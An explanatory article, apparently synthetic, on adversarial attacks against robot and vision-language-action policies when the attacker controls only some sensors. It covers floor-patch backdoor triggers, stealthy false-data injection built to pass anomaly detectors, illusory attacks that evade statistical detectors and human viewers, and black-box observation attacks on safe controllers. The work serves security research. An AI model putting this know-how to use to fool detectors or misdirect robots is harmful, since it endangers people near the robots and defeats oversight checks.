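# Adversarial attacks on robot policies when the attacker controls only some of the sensors

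## What a robot policy senses and what an attacker can change

An adversarial attack on a robot is a deliberate change to something the robot senses, intended to make it act wrongly. For example, a small wheeled robot might drive across a room to a goal, steering by a camera and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser light. If someone lays a printed square of paper on the floor along the route, the square appears in the camera image, but the distance readings don't change because the paper is flat and the laser sweeps above it. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup with a TurtleBot3, a low-cost research robot, and tests whether an attacker who controls only the camera image can still take over the steering.

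A policy turns such a robot's sensor readings into motion. It is a learned function, usually a neural network, that takes the current readings and outputs the next action. The policy's observation is everything it reads at one time step. Huang and colleagues write the observation as a pair, o = (x, s), where x is the camera image and s holds the other readings, and the policy π computes the action a = π(o). The patch replaces x with an altered image x̃ and leaves s unchanged, so the policy receives (x̃, s). An untouched sensor is one that the policy reads and the attacker does not alter. Papers also call such sensors uncontrollable or auxiliary.

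On the TurtleBot3, x is a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels and s is a list of 36 distances, one in ten of those that the LiDAR measures in a full turn. The action is two numbers, a forward speed and a turning rate. The patch covers 16 by 16 pixels, or 768 of the roughly 21,200 numbers in the observation. This share, under 4%, is a poor guide to how much the patch can change the action, because the formula a = π(o) allows a network to depend heavily on a few pixels and hardly at all on the LiDAR, or the reverse.

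The robot repeats this computation continually. Each action moves the robot, which changes what its sensors pick up, and the new readings are used to compute the next action. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of robot learning around this closed loop. The loop helps an attacker because a slight error in one action can put the robot in a situation its training never covered, where the next error is larger. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists this growth of small errors as one of four reasons why robots are harder to secure than language models or conventional control systems.

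The loop also lets an attack indirectly change the readings of sensors the attacker doesn't control. If the patch makes the robot veer toward a wall, the LiDAR readings accurately show that the wall is closer, so the policy can still correct itself if it uses s. Finding out whether it does requires a closed-loop test, in which each action changes what the robot senses next, rather than a comparison of the policy's outputs on recorded images.

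### What each sensor measures

A camera records the colour and brightness of the light that reaches it from each direction. An ordinary colour image contains no distances, so the policy has to infer them. Anything in view can change the image, so a patch on the floor only has to be within the frame to affect it.

A LiDAR sends out laser light and times its return. The TurtleBot3's LiDAR is two-dimensional, so it scans a single horizontal plane. It scans about seven times a second, while the camera delivers 22 to 24 frames a second. The LiDAR can't detect a printed sheet below that plane, but it could detect a cardboard box tall enough to reach it. A three-dimensional LiDAR would also measure the floor, though a flat sheet would add only its own thickness to the measured shape.

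Odometry is an estimate of the robot's own motion, usually from wheel rotation or from inertial sensors (accelerometers and gyroscopes). A paper patch on the floor does not change how far a wheel has turned. But some robots estimate their motion from the camera, by tracking how the scene shifts between frames, and a patch can affect that estimate. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which patches corrupted visual SLAM, the technique by which a robot maps its surroundings and locates itself from images.

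Proprioception is a robot's measurement of its own body. For an arm, *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) lists the position, velocity and torque of each joint, the pose of the end-effector (the hand or tool), and the opening and force of the gripper. Sensors inside the robot produce these numbers, so a patch cannot tamper with them. But what a paper calls "proprioceptive state" can include more than these body measurements. In the experiments in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it is 16 numbers, seven of which give the position and orientation of the robot's mobile base in the world. Zhao and colleagues warn that these seven carry localisation, not just feedback from the body. On a real robot, an attacker who can mislead the localisation system would therefore change part of s.

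In principle, an attacker could target any of these sensors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) surveys attacks that forge LiDAR returns, disturb gyroscopes with sound, or use one 3D-printed object to fool a camera and a LiDAR at the same time. An "untouched" sensor is therefore one that a particular attacker does not reach in a particular attack, and anyone who assumes a sensor is untouched has to justify that for the attack in question.

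### Policies that learn from reward and policies that learn from demonstrations

Huang and colleagues trained the TurtleBot3 policy with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more reward. The reward increased with forward speed, decreased slightly for turning and for being close to obstacles, and was set to −1 for a collision. They trained the policy in a simulator, mainly with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), then transferred it to the physical robot.

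Many recent robot arms run instead on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large networks that map camera images and an instruction in ordinary language to robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. A visual encoder turns the image into features, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the command. Most VLAs learn by behaviour cloning, which means they are trained to reproduce the actions in recorded expert demonstrations. Some predict an action chunk, which is a sequence of future actions, from a single observation. If the robot carries out the whole chunk before taking a new image, one attacked image affects every action in the chunk.

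The contents of s vary between VLAs. Zhao and colleagues report that almost all recent models take proprioception, but in incompatible ways. For example, π0.5 receives it as text in the prompt, while GR00T N1 feeds it directly to the part that generates actions. The original OpenVLA, which Wang and colleagues attack, takes none. Li and colleagues list it among the models that read joint or gripper state, but the paper that introduced it, *OpenVLA* (2024), is the better guide and names the restriction to a single image as a limitation. The difference matters because an attacker who controls the camera image controls everything a policy without s senses, so a successful attack on such a policy is no evidence about what untouched sensors can prevent.

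### Three meanings of "partial"

The word "partial" appears in this literature with three separate meanings, and the titles of papers are a poor guide to which one applies.

Partial control means that the attacker can alter some parts of the observation but not others, as with the floor patch. Huang and colleagues use the term "partial observability" in their paper's title, but their threat model (the statement of what an attacker knows, can alter and wants) describes partial control, since the attacker can change x but not s. They add that s differs from run to run because the robot approaches the patch from different places. The policy therefore receives the same patch with different distance readings, and a pattern that works with one set of readings may fail with another.

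Limited view refers to what the attacker sees while preparing the attack. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who observes only the first K frames of a run, 40 by default, in tasks that may last between 220 and 520 steps. The attacker uses those frames to design a single fixed patch, which stays in place for the rest of the run. They contrast this with earlier work in which the attacker could optimise over the entire run in advance, which hardly anyone outside a laboratory could do. The phrase "partially observable" in their title describes the attacker's view, not the policy's. The attacker can affect all of the policy's sensor input, because their equation for the policy is a = f(x, l), where l is the instruction, with no s term.

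In its older, technical sense, partial observability means that the robot's own sensors do not reveal the full state of the world, even without an attacker. An image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain, as Gao and colleagues note, and the robot may have to push the object gently to learn more. The standard formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a hidden state generates the observations and the policy must act on the observations alone.

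A delivery robot in fog faces all three if a passer-by watches it for ten seconds and then tapes a pattern to a wall.

### What the attacker can do

A digital attack edits sensor data inside the computer. A physical attack changes the scene, or the signal on its way to the sensor. Both kinds can be used against a real robot. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes a digital attack on a small robot car. The car's policy reads 130 numbers, of which 128 summarise the camera image and two are the measured forward speed and rate of turn. A workstation runs both the policy and the attack, and the attacker may shift any of the 130 numbers by up to a limit ε. A person standing beside the track could not do this without first breaking into the software.

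It is safer to classify an attack by what the attacker would have to change than by its label in the literature. For example, *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) describes one method as a physical attack, even though it edits data by adding the same perturbation to every input frame.

The commonest physical attack uses an adversarial patch, a printed or pasted pattern that the attacker has optimised to make a model err when the camera sees it. In simulation, the researcher pastes the pattern into the image:

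x̃ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p

Here p is the pattern, M is a mask with the value 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A real camera sees the patch at changing angles and sizes, so a patch optimised for one fixed position will probably work poorly. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) therefore searches for one pattern, within a limit on its area, that does damage on average over many scenes and random positions, skews and rotations.

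An attacker with access to training can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that is activated later by a chosen cue, the trigger. The attacker wants the backdoored policy to act normally on clean observations, π(o) ≈ π_clean(o), and to produce the attacker's chosen action when the trigger is in view. The printed square in the TurtleBot3 experiment is a trigger. It works because someone tampered with the training, whereas an adversarial patch, which may look much the same, exploits weaknesses that an honestly trained model already has. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, observes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the data at run time. To use one against a robot, an attacker therefore needs access first to the training pipeline and later to the place where the robot operates.

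Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond, perhaps, the system's answers to queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box attacks are less realistic, and researchers use them mainly to test the worst case. Of the 29 attacks on camera-based perception that Li, Zheng and colleagues tabulate, 20 are white-box.

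The middle category, gray-box, is used loosely. Wang and colleagues describe their attacker as gray-box, but the method reads the model's internal attention maps and optimises the patch with gradients (the direction in which each pixel should change to worsen the output). In practice that requires the model's weights or something close to them. Assuming such access may be fair for a robot that runs a publicly released model, but it is a strong assumption for a proprietary model. The attacker of the robot car had no such access and fitted a surrogate, a stand-in model, to recordings of the car driving.

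The attacker's knowledge of the defence also matters. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defence is in use and designs the attack to defeat it. Attacks designed without this knowledge are a much easier test of a defence.

### Between the policy's command and the motors

A policy's output usually passes through a control stack before it reaches the motors. This software may limit speed, smooth commands and avoid collisions. If we treat the stack as a function C, the robot executes C(a) when the policy proposes an action a. Under a camera attack, it executes C(π(x̃, s)). Because the stack can alter a, measuring how much an attack changes a does not show how much it changes the robot's movement.

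Huang and colleagues' robot has a minimal C. Their software keeps the forward speed between 0 and 0.22 metres per second, caps the turning rate, and orders a stop once the nearest LiDAR reading falls below 16 centimetres, at which point it already counts a collision. These limits would catch an absurd command, but one of the attacker's target behaviours is to drive straight ahead at 90% of top speed, which is within the limits, so C passes the command on.

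*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes a more capable C, a safety filter. If the proposed action satisfies a learned safety constraint, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise the filter searches for the nearest action that it can certify as safe, and if it finds none, a fallback policy takes over. Such a filter also needs sensor readings to judge what is safe. If it measures clearance with the LiDAR, a floor patch does not affect those measurements, so the LiDAR can protect the robot even when the policy ignores LiDAR data. If the filter relies on the same camera as the policy, it is vulnerable to the same attack.

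### Attack success rate and clean success rate

Papers mainly report two percentages. The clean success rate (CSR) is the share of trials without an attack in which the robot completes its task. For a backdoor, CSR also measures concealment, because a policy that drives badly without the trigger is more likely to be inspected. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked trials in which the attacker's goal is met. Studies set different goals, so their ASRs can be hard to compare.

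Wang and colleagues count every failed task as a success for the attacker, so their attack success rate (ASR) is one minus the robot's success rate under attack. This includes failures that would have happened anyway. On one of its two tasks, their physical arm succeeded in 72% of trials without any patch, so the ASR would be 28% with no attack. They also report a normalised version that gives partial credit when the robot finishes late.

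Huang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the robot carries out the specific behaviour the attacker chose, such as a right turn. This is usually harder than causing task failure, and an ASR of 80% on it is not equivalent to 80% task failure. If a robot sees the patch and hits a chair instead of making the chosen turn, the attack fails by Huang and colleagues' definition but succeeds by Wang and colleagues'.

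## What theory says when only some sensors are compromised

Control engineers have solved a simplified version of the floor-patch problem, called secure state estimation. A machine has p sensors, and an attacker can set the readings of any k of them to any values. The defender must work out the machine's true state from the readings without knowing which k sensors are compromised.

The state of a machine is the list of numbers that, together with its commands, determines how it moves next. For a cart on a rail, these are position and velocity. The symbol q stands for the state, since x and s already stand for the image and the other readings. In a linear system without noise, q_{t+1} = A q_t and the readings are y_t = C q_t. The matrix A describes the motion, and each row of C describes one sensor. The equations omit the commands because the estimator has access to them and can subtract their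 effect.

Such a system is observable if the readings over several time steps determine its state. A sensor that measures the cart's position makes it observable, because two successive positions also give the velocity. A sensor that measures only wheel speed does not, because a cart that starts at the door and one that starts at the window give identical readings for as long as they roll at the same speed.

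### Recovering the state from partly false readings

Without noise, an estimator can recover the true state under an attack on any k sensors if and only if the system stays observable after any 2k sensors are removed. In *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) credit this condition to earlier work and explain the factor of two using the theory of error-correcting codes.

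Suppose an attacker can falsify any k sensors, and two states differ in only 2k sensor readings. If the machine is in state 1, the attacker can change k of those readings to fit state 2. If it is in state 2, the attacker can change the other k to fit state 1. Both attacks produce the same data, so no estimator can tell the two states apart. If every pair of states differs in at least 2k + 1 readings, the data will still match the true state on more sensors than any other state. k + 1 differences are enough to detect an attack, so detection only requires the system to stay observable after any k sensors are removed.

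For example, three sensors measure the position of a stationary cart and read 5, 5 and 8 metres. At most one is under attack. The position must be 5, because a true position of 8 would mean two sensors were wrong. With only two sensors, reading 5 and 8, the attack is obvious, but the position could be either 5 or 8.

*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) sorts these cases by how many states remain plausible when an attacker controls up to k sensors. If the state can still be determined after removing any 2k sensors, only one state is plausible. If it can be determined after removing any k sensors but not any 2k, a finite number are plausible. If it can't always be determined even after removing k, there may be infinitely many.

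A controller can sometimes act safely without knowing which plausible state is the true one. Tan and colleagues choose an action that satisfies a safety condition in every plausible state. Suppose a cart could be at 5 or 8 metres, with a wall at 10 metres, and may use up at most half of its remaining distance in one step. It could advance 2.5 metres from the first position but only 1 metre from the second, so the controller allows 1 metre. The cart may therefore move far more slowly than it needs to.

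Noise makes this harder, because readings may differ slightly, such as 5.0 and 5.1, without any attack. Mishra and colleagues search for a group of p − k sensors whose readings agree, over a long enough period, with a single estimate from a Kalman filter, the standard method for combining a motion model with noisy measurements. The error is about what the least informative group of p − k untouched sensors would give, and they prove that no method can guarantee a smaller error.

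*Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors* (Ren, Mo and colleagues, 2019) shows that a trimmed mean is optimal for estimating a constant quantity from identical sensors. The estimator averages each sensor's readings over time, discards the highest and lowest averages, and takes the mean of the rest.

Both methods assume that the attacker compromises the same k sensors throughout. Ren and colleagues warn that such estimators can fail completely if the set changes over time. This matters for a robot with cameras on several sides, because a patch on a wall leaves one camera's view and enters another's as the robot drives past.

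### Robot sensors are not interchangeable

In the example with three position sensors, any one can replace any other. A mobile robot is more likely to have a position estimate from its camera, another from its LiDAR, and odometry from its wheels. The guarantee no longer holds for these three sensors, because removing the camera and the LiDAR leaves only odometry, which measures motion rather than position.

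Suppose the robot is standing still, the camera gives a position of 8 metres, the LiDAR gives 5, and the wheels have not turned. The wheel reading is consistent with both positions, so the robot cannot use it to tell which is right. Knowing its position a moment earlier would help, because a real move from 5 to 8 requires three metres of wheel rotation. But an attacker could evade this check by shifting the camera's estimate slowly enough for the drift to pass as wheel slip.

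The floor patch is a harder case. Modeling it adds a number m to the state, equal to 1 if there is a marking on the floor ahead and 0 otherwise. Only the camera measures m, since the LiDAR scans above the floor. Without the camera, m is unobservable, so according to the theory there is no guarantee of even detecting a false value. The designer could have the robot ignore anything the LiDAR doesn't confirm, but it would then ignore real stop lines too.

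Sensors that measure different quantities can still back each other up. In *Fast state estimation under sensor attacks*, An and Yang (2020) group sensors by the information in their readings over time. In a model of an F-16 aircraft, the sensors for pitch rate and for angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) fall into one group, because the aircraft's dynamics tie the two quantities together so closely that the history of either determines the history of the other. The cart's position and wheel-speed sensors do not form such a group, because a history of speeds does not give the position, even though a history of positions gives the speed.

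The general theory does not account for which sensor is exposed, but a robot's designer often knows this. If an attacker can plausibly reach only the camera, the robot does not need a vote. It can take its clearance from the LiDAR alone, as a LiDAR-based safety filter does, but that does not help with m or with a task such as picking up the red cup.

### An attack that no detector can find

So far the attacker has been free to send absurd readings. Many control systems have an anomaly detector that triggers a recovery procedure, so a careful attacker wants the data to look normal. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, study this problem for a controller that reads images as well as ordinary sensors. In the notation used here, their model is:

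q_{t+1} = f(q_t) + B a_t + w_t

x_t = G(q_t)

s_t = C q_t + v_t

a_t = π(x_t, s_t)

The plant is the machine under control. The function f describes how it moves when no action is applied, B a_t is the effect of the action, and w_t and v_t are random noise. G is the unknown process that turns a state into an image. For example, it turns a car's position in its lane into a view of the road. The detector receives the physical readings s and a partial estimate of the state that a neural network extracts from the image. It uses the whole history of these inputs to decide whether to raise an alarm.

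The attacker picks a small false displacement d and supplies the data that the plant would produce at q − d:

x̃_t = G(q_t − d_t),  s̃_t = C(q_t − d_t) + v_t

The attacker then lets d evolve as the uncontrolled plant would, d_{t+1} = f(d_t). To see why this works for a linear plant, f(q) = Aq, let e = q − d be the displayed state. Subtracting the equation for d from the equation for q gives e_{t+1} = A e_t + B a_t + w_t, where the controller computes a_t from data about e. The displayed state therefore evolves exactly as the plant's state would without an attack. The controller keeps e close to its target and the detector receives ordinary-looking data, while the true state, q = e + d, moves away as d grows.

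How ordinary the data look can be made precise without naming a detector. Let P be the probability distribution of the detector's full history in normal operation, and Q its distribution under attack. The total variation distance between them is

TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |P(h) − Q(h)| dh,

taken over all possible histories h. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For any detector at all, including ones nobody has invented, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV(P, Q).

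Total variation is awkward to compute over a long history, so Khazraei and colleagues bound it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which they can add up step by step: KL(Q‖P) = ∫ Q(h) log(Q(h)/P(h)) dh. They call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector can gain more than ε over random guessing, and they prove that an attack is ε-stealthy if KL(Q‖P) ≤ log(1/(1 − ε²)). For ε = 0.1, this limit is about 0.01, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch at most 15% of attacks.

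Their theorems give sufficient conditions for a stealthy attack that drives the plant as far from its target as the attacker likes. They assume that the controller normally returns the plant to its target at an exponential rate, and that the uncontrolled plant is unstable, so a small displacement keeps growing. For nonlinear systems, they also assume that f and the controller are smooth enough relative to the rate of return. The attacker is assumed to know the plant's dynamics and be able to replace the sensor data. An attacker who can also estimate the true state accurately can come arbitrarily close to perfect stealth. Without such an estimate, pushing a nonlinear plant further makes the attack easier to detect.

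The attacker benefits if the uncontrolled plant diverges faster or if the controlled system converges faster. With faster divergence, d reaches a dangerous size sooner, so the noise and the normal motion need to stay within bounds for less time. Faster convergence makes the attack harder to detect. When the attack begins, the displayed state differs from the normal one by the initial d, and this difference is the evidence a detector could use. The KL bound grows with the sum of the squares of this difference over time. A well-tuned controller corrects errors quickly, so it also removes this difference quickly and less evidence accumulates.

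Khazraei and colleagues tested the attack in two simulations. In one, a learned controller balanced an inverted pendulum using images and a sensor that measured its rate of rotation, and the attacks drove the pendulum to unsafe angles. In the other, a learned controller kept a car in its lane at 25 metres per second. The attack moved the car to either side of the road, and over 1,000 runs two standard detectors raised alarms about as often as they did without an attack.

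The attacker in these experiments replaces every image digitally. Khazraei and colleagues argue that this would require access to the camera's firmware, its driver software or its connection to the controller. A printed patch would not work because it would have to show a correctly shifted scene at every step.

### Which physical sensors the attacker needs

Khazraei and colleagues say that images alone may not be enough for a stealthy attack. In their equations, the attack subtracts C d from the physical readings, so the attacker must alter every sensor whose reading would change if the plant moved by d, and can leave the rest alone. The theorems assume the attacker controls all of these sensors, so they don't cover an attacker who has the camera but lacks one of the others. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic,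 2023) makes the same assumption for general nonlinear plants and relaxes it only for some systems, including linear ones.

For linear plants with a Kalman filter, *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jovanov and Pajic, 2017) draws on earlier results to give the exact conditions under which an attacker can make the estimation error grow without limit while barely raising the alarm rate. The plant must have a direction v in which displacements do not die out (an eigenvector of the state matrix A with an eigenvalue of absolute value 1 or more). The attacker must control every sensor that responds to a displacement along v. The false readings must also be able to push the filter's error in that direction, which is usually possible if the filter gives the compromised sensors some weight.

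By this condition, an attacker who controls only the pendulum's camera images cannot produce an unlimited stealthy error. In a linear model of the pendulum near upright, with the simulation's parameters, the direction of falling combines each radian of tilt with about 3.6 radians per second of rotation. The rate sensor measures that rotation, so its untouched readings would contradict the false angle.

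The car is different because a pure sideways displacement neither grows nor shrinks by itself and does not affect the heading sensor. By Jovanov and Pajic's condition, an attacker who controls only the camera can therefore make the car drift slowly out of its lane. Khazraei and colleagues also falsified the heading by 0.001 radians, which at 25 metres per second corresponds to a sideways drift of 2.5 centimetres per second, or 75 centimetres in half a minute.

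If the attacker left the heading sensor alone, a drift at that rate would leave a steady mismatch between heading and apparent position, only a tenth as large as the standard deviation of the heading noise. A detector with a short memory would hardly react, but one that averaged thousands of readings could find it. The two papers differ on this point. Jovanov and Pajic limit how much the attack may raise the alarm rate at any moment, whereas Khazraei and colleagues limit the evidence of an attack in the whole history.

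The same reasoning applies to a wheeled robot. Odometry does not respond to a constant error in position, so it cannot by itself stop a slow drift in a camera-based position estimate. A LiDAR that locates the robot relative to the walls does respond to such an error, so an attacker would have to compromise it as well.

Jovanov and Pajic also show that a stealthy attacker cannot cause an unlimited error if all the sensor data are genuine for only a few consecutive steps at regular intervals. In three automotive case studies, authenticating fewer than 10% of messages kept control satisfactory. A patch that drops out of view also gives the robot genuine images some of the time, but even a limited error can be large enough for the robot to hit a wall.

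### Attacks on policies trained by reinforcement learning

These results rely on a model of the plant. Reinforcement learning usually does without one, and its theory of sensor attacks starts from the policy. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard framework, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, the attacker replaces the true observation o with a false one, õ, from an allowed set B(o). The policy acts on õ, but the environment evolves from its true state.

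For a fixed policy, the worst an attacker can do satisfies a recursive equation:

V(o) = min over õ in B(o) of Σ_a π(a | õ) Σ_{o′} p(o′ | o, a) [R(o, a, o′) + γ V(o′)]

V is the policy's expected total reward, R is the reward for one step, p is the probability of each next situation, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The false observation appears only inside π because it changes only the choice of action.

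An ordinary decision process always has a deterministic policy that is best in every situation. Zhang and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails under attack. The attacker can exploit a deterministic policy's predictability. In a three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an attack earns nothing under attack, while acting at random still earns some reward. There may also be no policy that is best in every situation, since doing better in one can mean doing worse in another.

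They also show that the loss in expected reward is at most α times the largest total variation distance between π(· | o) and π(· | õ), where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|. Their training method is based on this bound and penalises policies whose actions change a lot under small changes in the observation. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward for a single step, but no attack could reduce the expected reward by more than 200 times that single-step reward. The bound is therefore useful only if the largest total variation distance is below about 0.01.

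Zhang and colleagues let the attacker alter any part of the observation, within the limits of B(o). A camera-only attacker can choose only the pairs (x̃, s) in that set where s keeps its true value. Since this attacker minimises over fewer options, the worst case cannot be worse, but it may be just as bad. If the policy's action does not depend on s, a camera-only attacker can do as much harm as one who controls both inputs.

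Suppose a robot advances only if its camera and LiDAR both report a clear path. An attacker who controls the camera cannot make the robot hit an obstacle that the LiDAR detects, but can keep it stopped indefinitely by faking an obstacle. If the robot follows the camera alone, the same attacker can cause either the collision or the stop. The rule for combining the readings therefore determines which attacks the uncompromised LiDAR prevents.

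Zhang and colleagues' definition also requires the false observation to be a possible state. A patched image paired with genuine LiDAR readings may not correspond to any real situation, but a neural network will still compute an action from the pair, so a model of camera attacks has to allow such pairs.

### Illusory attacks

An impossible pair is also a clue that something is wrong. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) require the attacker to avoid leaving such clues. Their attacker minimises the policy's reward while keeping the KL divergence between the distributions of observation-action histories without and with the attack within a limit ε. They call an attack perfect if the divergence is zero, because no statistical test on the history can then detect it.

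The paper illustrates this with a one-step problem. The world starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the correct action depends on the state. An unrestricted attacker always shows the wrong state, which cuts the expected reward from 1 to 0. But state 1 now appears two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, and a defender who watches enough runs will notice. The perfect illusory attacker always shows state 2 when the true state is 1, and shows state 1 half the time when the true state is 2. Each state then appears as often as it should, so the attack is undetectable, and it does only slightly less damage, cutting the expected reward to 1/6.

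If the robot has a second sensor that the attacker can read but not alter, the attacker must preserve how often each pair of readings occurs to stay undetectable. With no second sensor, the attack misleads the policy in two-thirds of runs. If the second sensor identifies the state correctly 80% of the time, the attacker can show the wrong state in at most 40% of runs. If it is always correct, the attacker can never show the wrong state, because every false reading would create a pair that never occurs naturally. In this two-state problem, the limit is twice the error rate of the best guess from the untouched sensor alone. A sensor that carries no information about what the attacker is falsifying, such as a LiDAR when the attack uses a flat patch, does not lower the limit.

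Franzmeyer and colleagues tested learned illusory attacks in four simulated control tasks, where the attacker could alter the whole observation. A detector set to a 3% false-alarm rate almost always caught conventional attacks but rarely caught illusory ones. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks also recognised the conventional attacks, but they judged illusory attacks unsuspicious about as often as normal runs. Ten participants are too few to show that people cannot tell the difference. The attacker also had considerable advantages, such as knowing how the environment responds to actions and being able to train against the fixed policy.

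### Policies without an estimator or a detector

The TurtleBot3 policy has no explicit state estimate and no alarm. Most VLAs are similar, so it is not obvious which of these theorems apply to them.

The impossibility results apply to every policy, however it was trained. If two situations produce the same readings after the attacker has altered them, a policy has the same probability of choosing each action in both. For the original OpenVLA, whose only sensor is its camera, the theory does not guarantee that an attack can even be detected.

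The possibility results do not carry over as easily to trained networks. They show that the readings contain enough information to recover the truth and that a suitable algorithm can extract it, but training on clean data does little to make a network learn that algorithm. In the example with three position sensors, all three readings agree throughout training, so a policy that copies the third sensor performs just as well as one that takes the median. When an attacker changes the third reading to 8, the median is still 5, but the policy that copies the third sensor is wrong by three metres. A policy that reads only the current time step also cannot compare wheel speed with the change in position since the last step.

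An attacker's task is much easier when there is no detector. Khazraei and colleagues' attacker must falsify all the affected sensors consistently and needs an unstable plant. Against a policy with no alarm, even a conspicuous patch works if it changes the action. A wheeled robot on a level floor does not tip over or run away when left alone, but it will still hit a wall if the policy steers it into one. A system can therefore meet none of the conditions in their theorems and still be easy to attack, and they note that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Adding a detector, such as the consistency checks that researchers have built for VLAs, would again require the attacker to be stealthy.

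Zhang and colleagues' bound applies directly to a learned policy because it refers only to how π responds to its input. For a camera-only attacker, the relevant quantity is how far the action probabilities can move when x changes and s does not. That depends on the weights the network learned, so it has to be measured on the trained policy.

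## Simulation studies in which the attacker edits the policy's input

Researchers usually make that measurement in a simulator, where they can write false values straight into the policy's input. The standard attack treats the observation at time step t as one list of numbers and adds a small change to it:

õ_t = o_t + δ_t, where |δ_{t,i}| ≤ ε for every i

The index i runs over every number in the observation, and the budget ε is the most that any one number may change. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, the allowed set B(o) is then a box around the true observation. The same limit applies whichever sensor a number came from, so this attacker has slight control over every sensor, whereas a floor patch gives complete control over a few camera pixels.

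To choose the perturbation δ, the attacker needs the gradient of the policy or of a stand-in model. The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient's sign to determine whether raising or lowering each input number would make the policy's output worse, then moves the number by ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and clips any number that has moved more than ε from its original value.

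### A worked example with LiDAR distances

Suppose a robot drives down a corridor and measures four distances: 0.80 metres to the left, 1.20 to the front left, 1.10 to the front right and 0.90 to the right. Its policy adds the two left distances, subtracts the two right ones and multiplies the result by 0.5 to get a turning rate in radians per second. Both sides add up to 2.00, so the robot drives straight.

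With ε = 0.05, the attacker adds 5 centimetres to each left reading and subtracts 5 centimetres from each right one. The policy receives 0.85, 1.25, 1.05 and 0.85, and turns left at 0.10 radians per second. Changing only one reading would produce a quarter of that. With 36 readings of the same weight, the coordinated change would produce 0.9 radians per second, while independent random errors of 5 centimetres would typically produce about 0.15, because they mostly cancel.

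In a closed loop, the attack would do this robot little harm. As the robot drifts left, the true left distances shrink, so it should settle about 5 centimetres off-centre. Neural networks, however, can respond far more steeply to certain combinations of readings, and an attacker can use the gradient to find them.

It is hard to think of a physical event that would make the same changes. LiDAR noise can be a few centimetres, but it isn't tailored to the policy's weights. A cardboard box shortens some readings by much more than 5 centimetres and lengthens none. An attacker firing a laser at the sensor would have to shift each return by a specific amount, in time with the scan. A thin film on a camera lens could alter every pixel slightly, but it would stay the same while δ_t changes with each frame. Malicious software between the sensors and the policy could easily make all these changes, so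 the attack is best read as a model of a compromised computer, or as a stress test.

### Attacking a safe controller using recordings

Safe reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, the attacker tries to raise that cost without seeing the controller's weights or sending it test inputs. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a simulator of the same task, including its reward. During the attack, they can also read and rewrite the observation at every step.

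The attacker builds three models from this material. The constraint model ĉ learns to give a score near −1 to observations from the recordings and near +1 to observations that the attacker's own learner reaches in the simulator. Its training data has no labels for real safety violations. The attacker hopes that the places the safe demonstrator avoided are mostly dangerous. The attacker trains the learner to earn reward while avoiding high scores from ĉ, and the final version becomes the surrogate policy π_s. A dynamics model f, fitted to the recordings, predicts the next observation from the current one and an action.

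At each step, the attacker searches for the δ that maximises

ĉ( f( o_t, π_s(o_t + δ) ) ).

The surrogate picks an action from the false observation, the dynamics model predicts where that action leads from the true observation, and the constraint model scores the result. The attacker adjusts the false observation over 25 small gradient steps, then sends it to the real controller. The attack works if the controller makes the same error as the surrogate.

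The researchers tested this on four tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, a set of simulated cars and drones, and on MetaDrive, a driving simulator. An episode's cost is the number of steps that break the task's rule. Episodes last at most 300 steps, or 1,001 in MetaDrive.

| Task | Rule | Largest ε reported | Mean cost without attack | Mean cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | Stay within side boundaries | 0.20 | 1.14 | 124.80 |
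| CarRun | Stay in a corridor and under a speed limit | 0.20 | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| DroneRun | Stay in a corridor and under a speed limit | 0.20 | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| DroneCircle | Stay within side boundaries | 0.05 | 0.16 | 54.82 |
| MetaDrive | Stay under 10 km/h | 0.007 | 0.01 | 11.93 |

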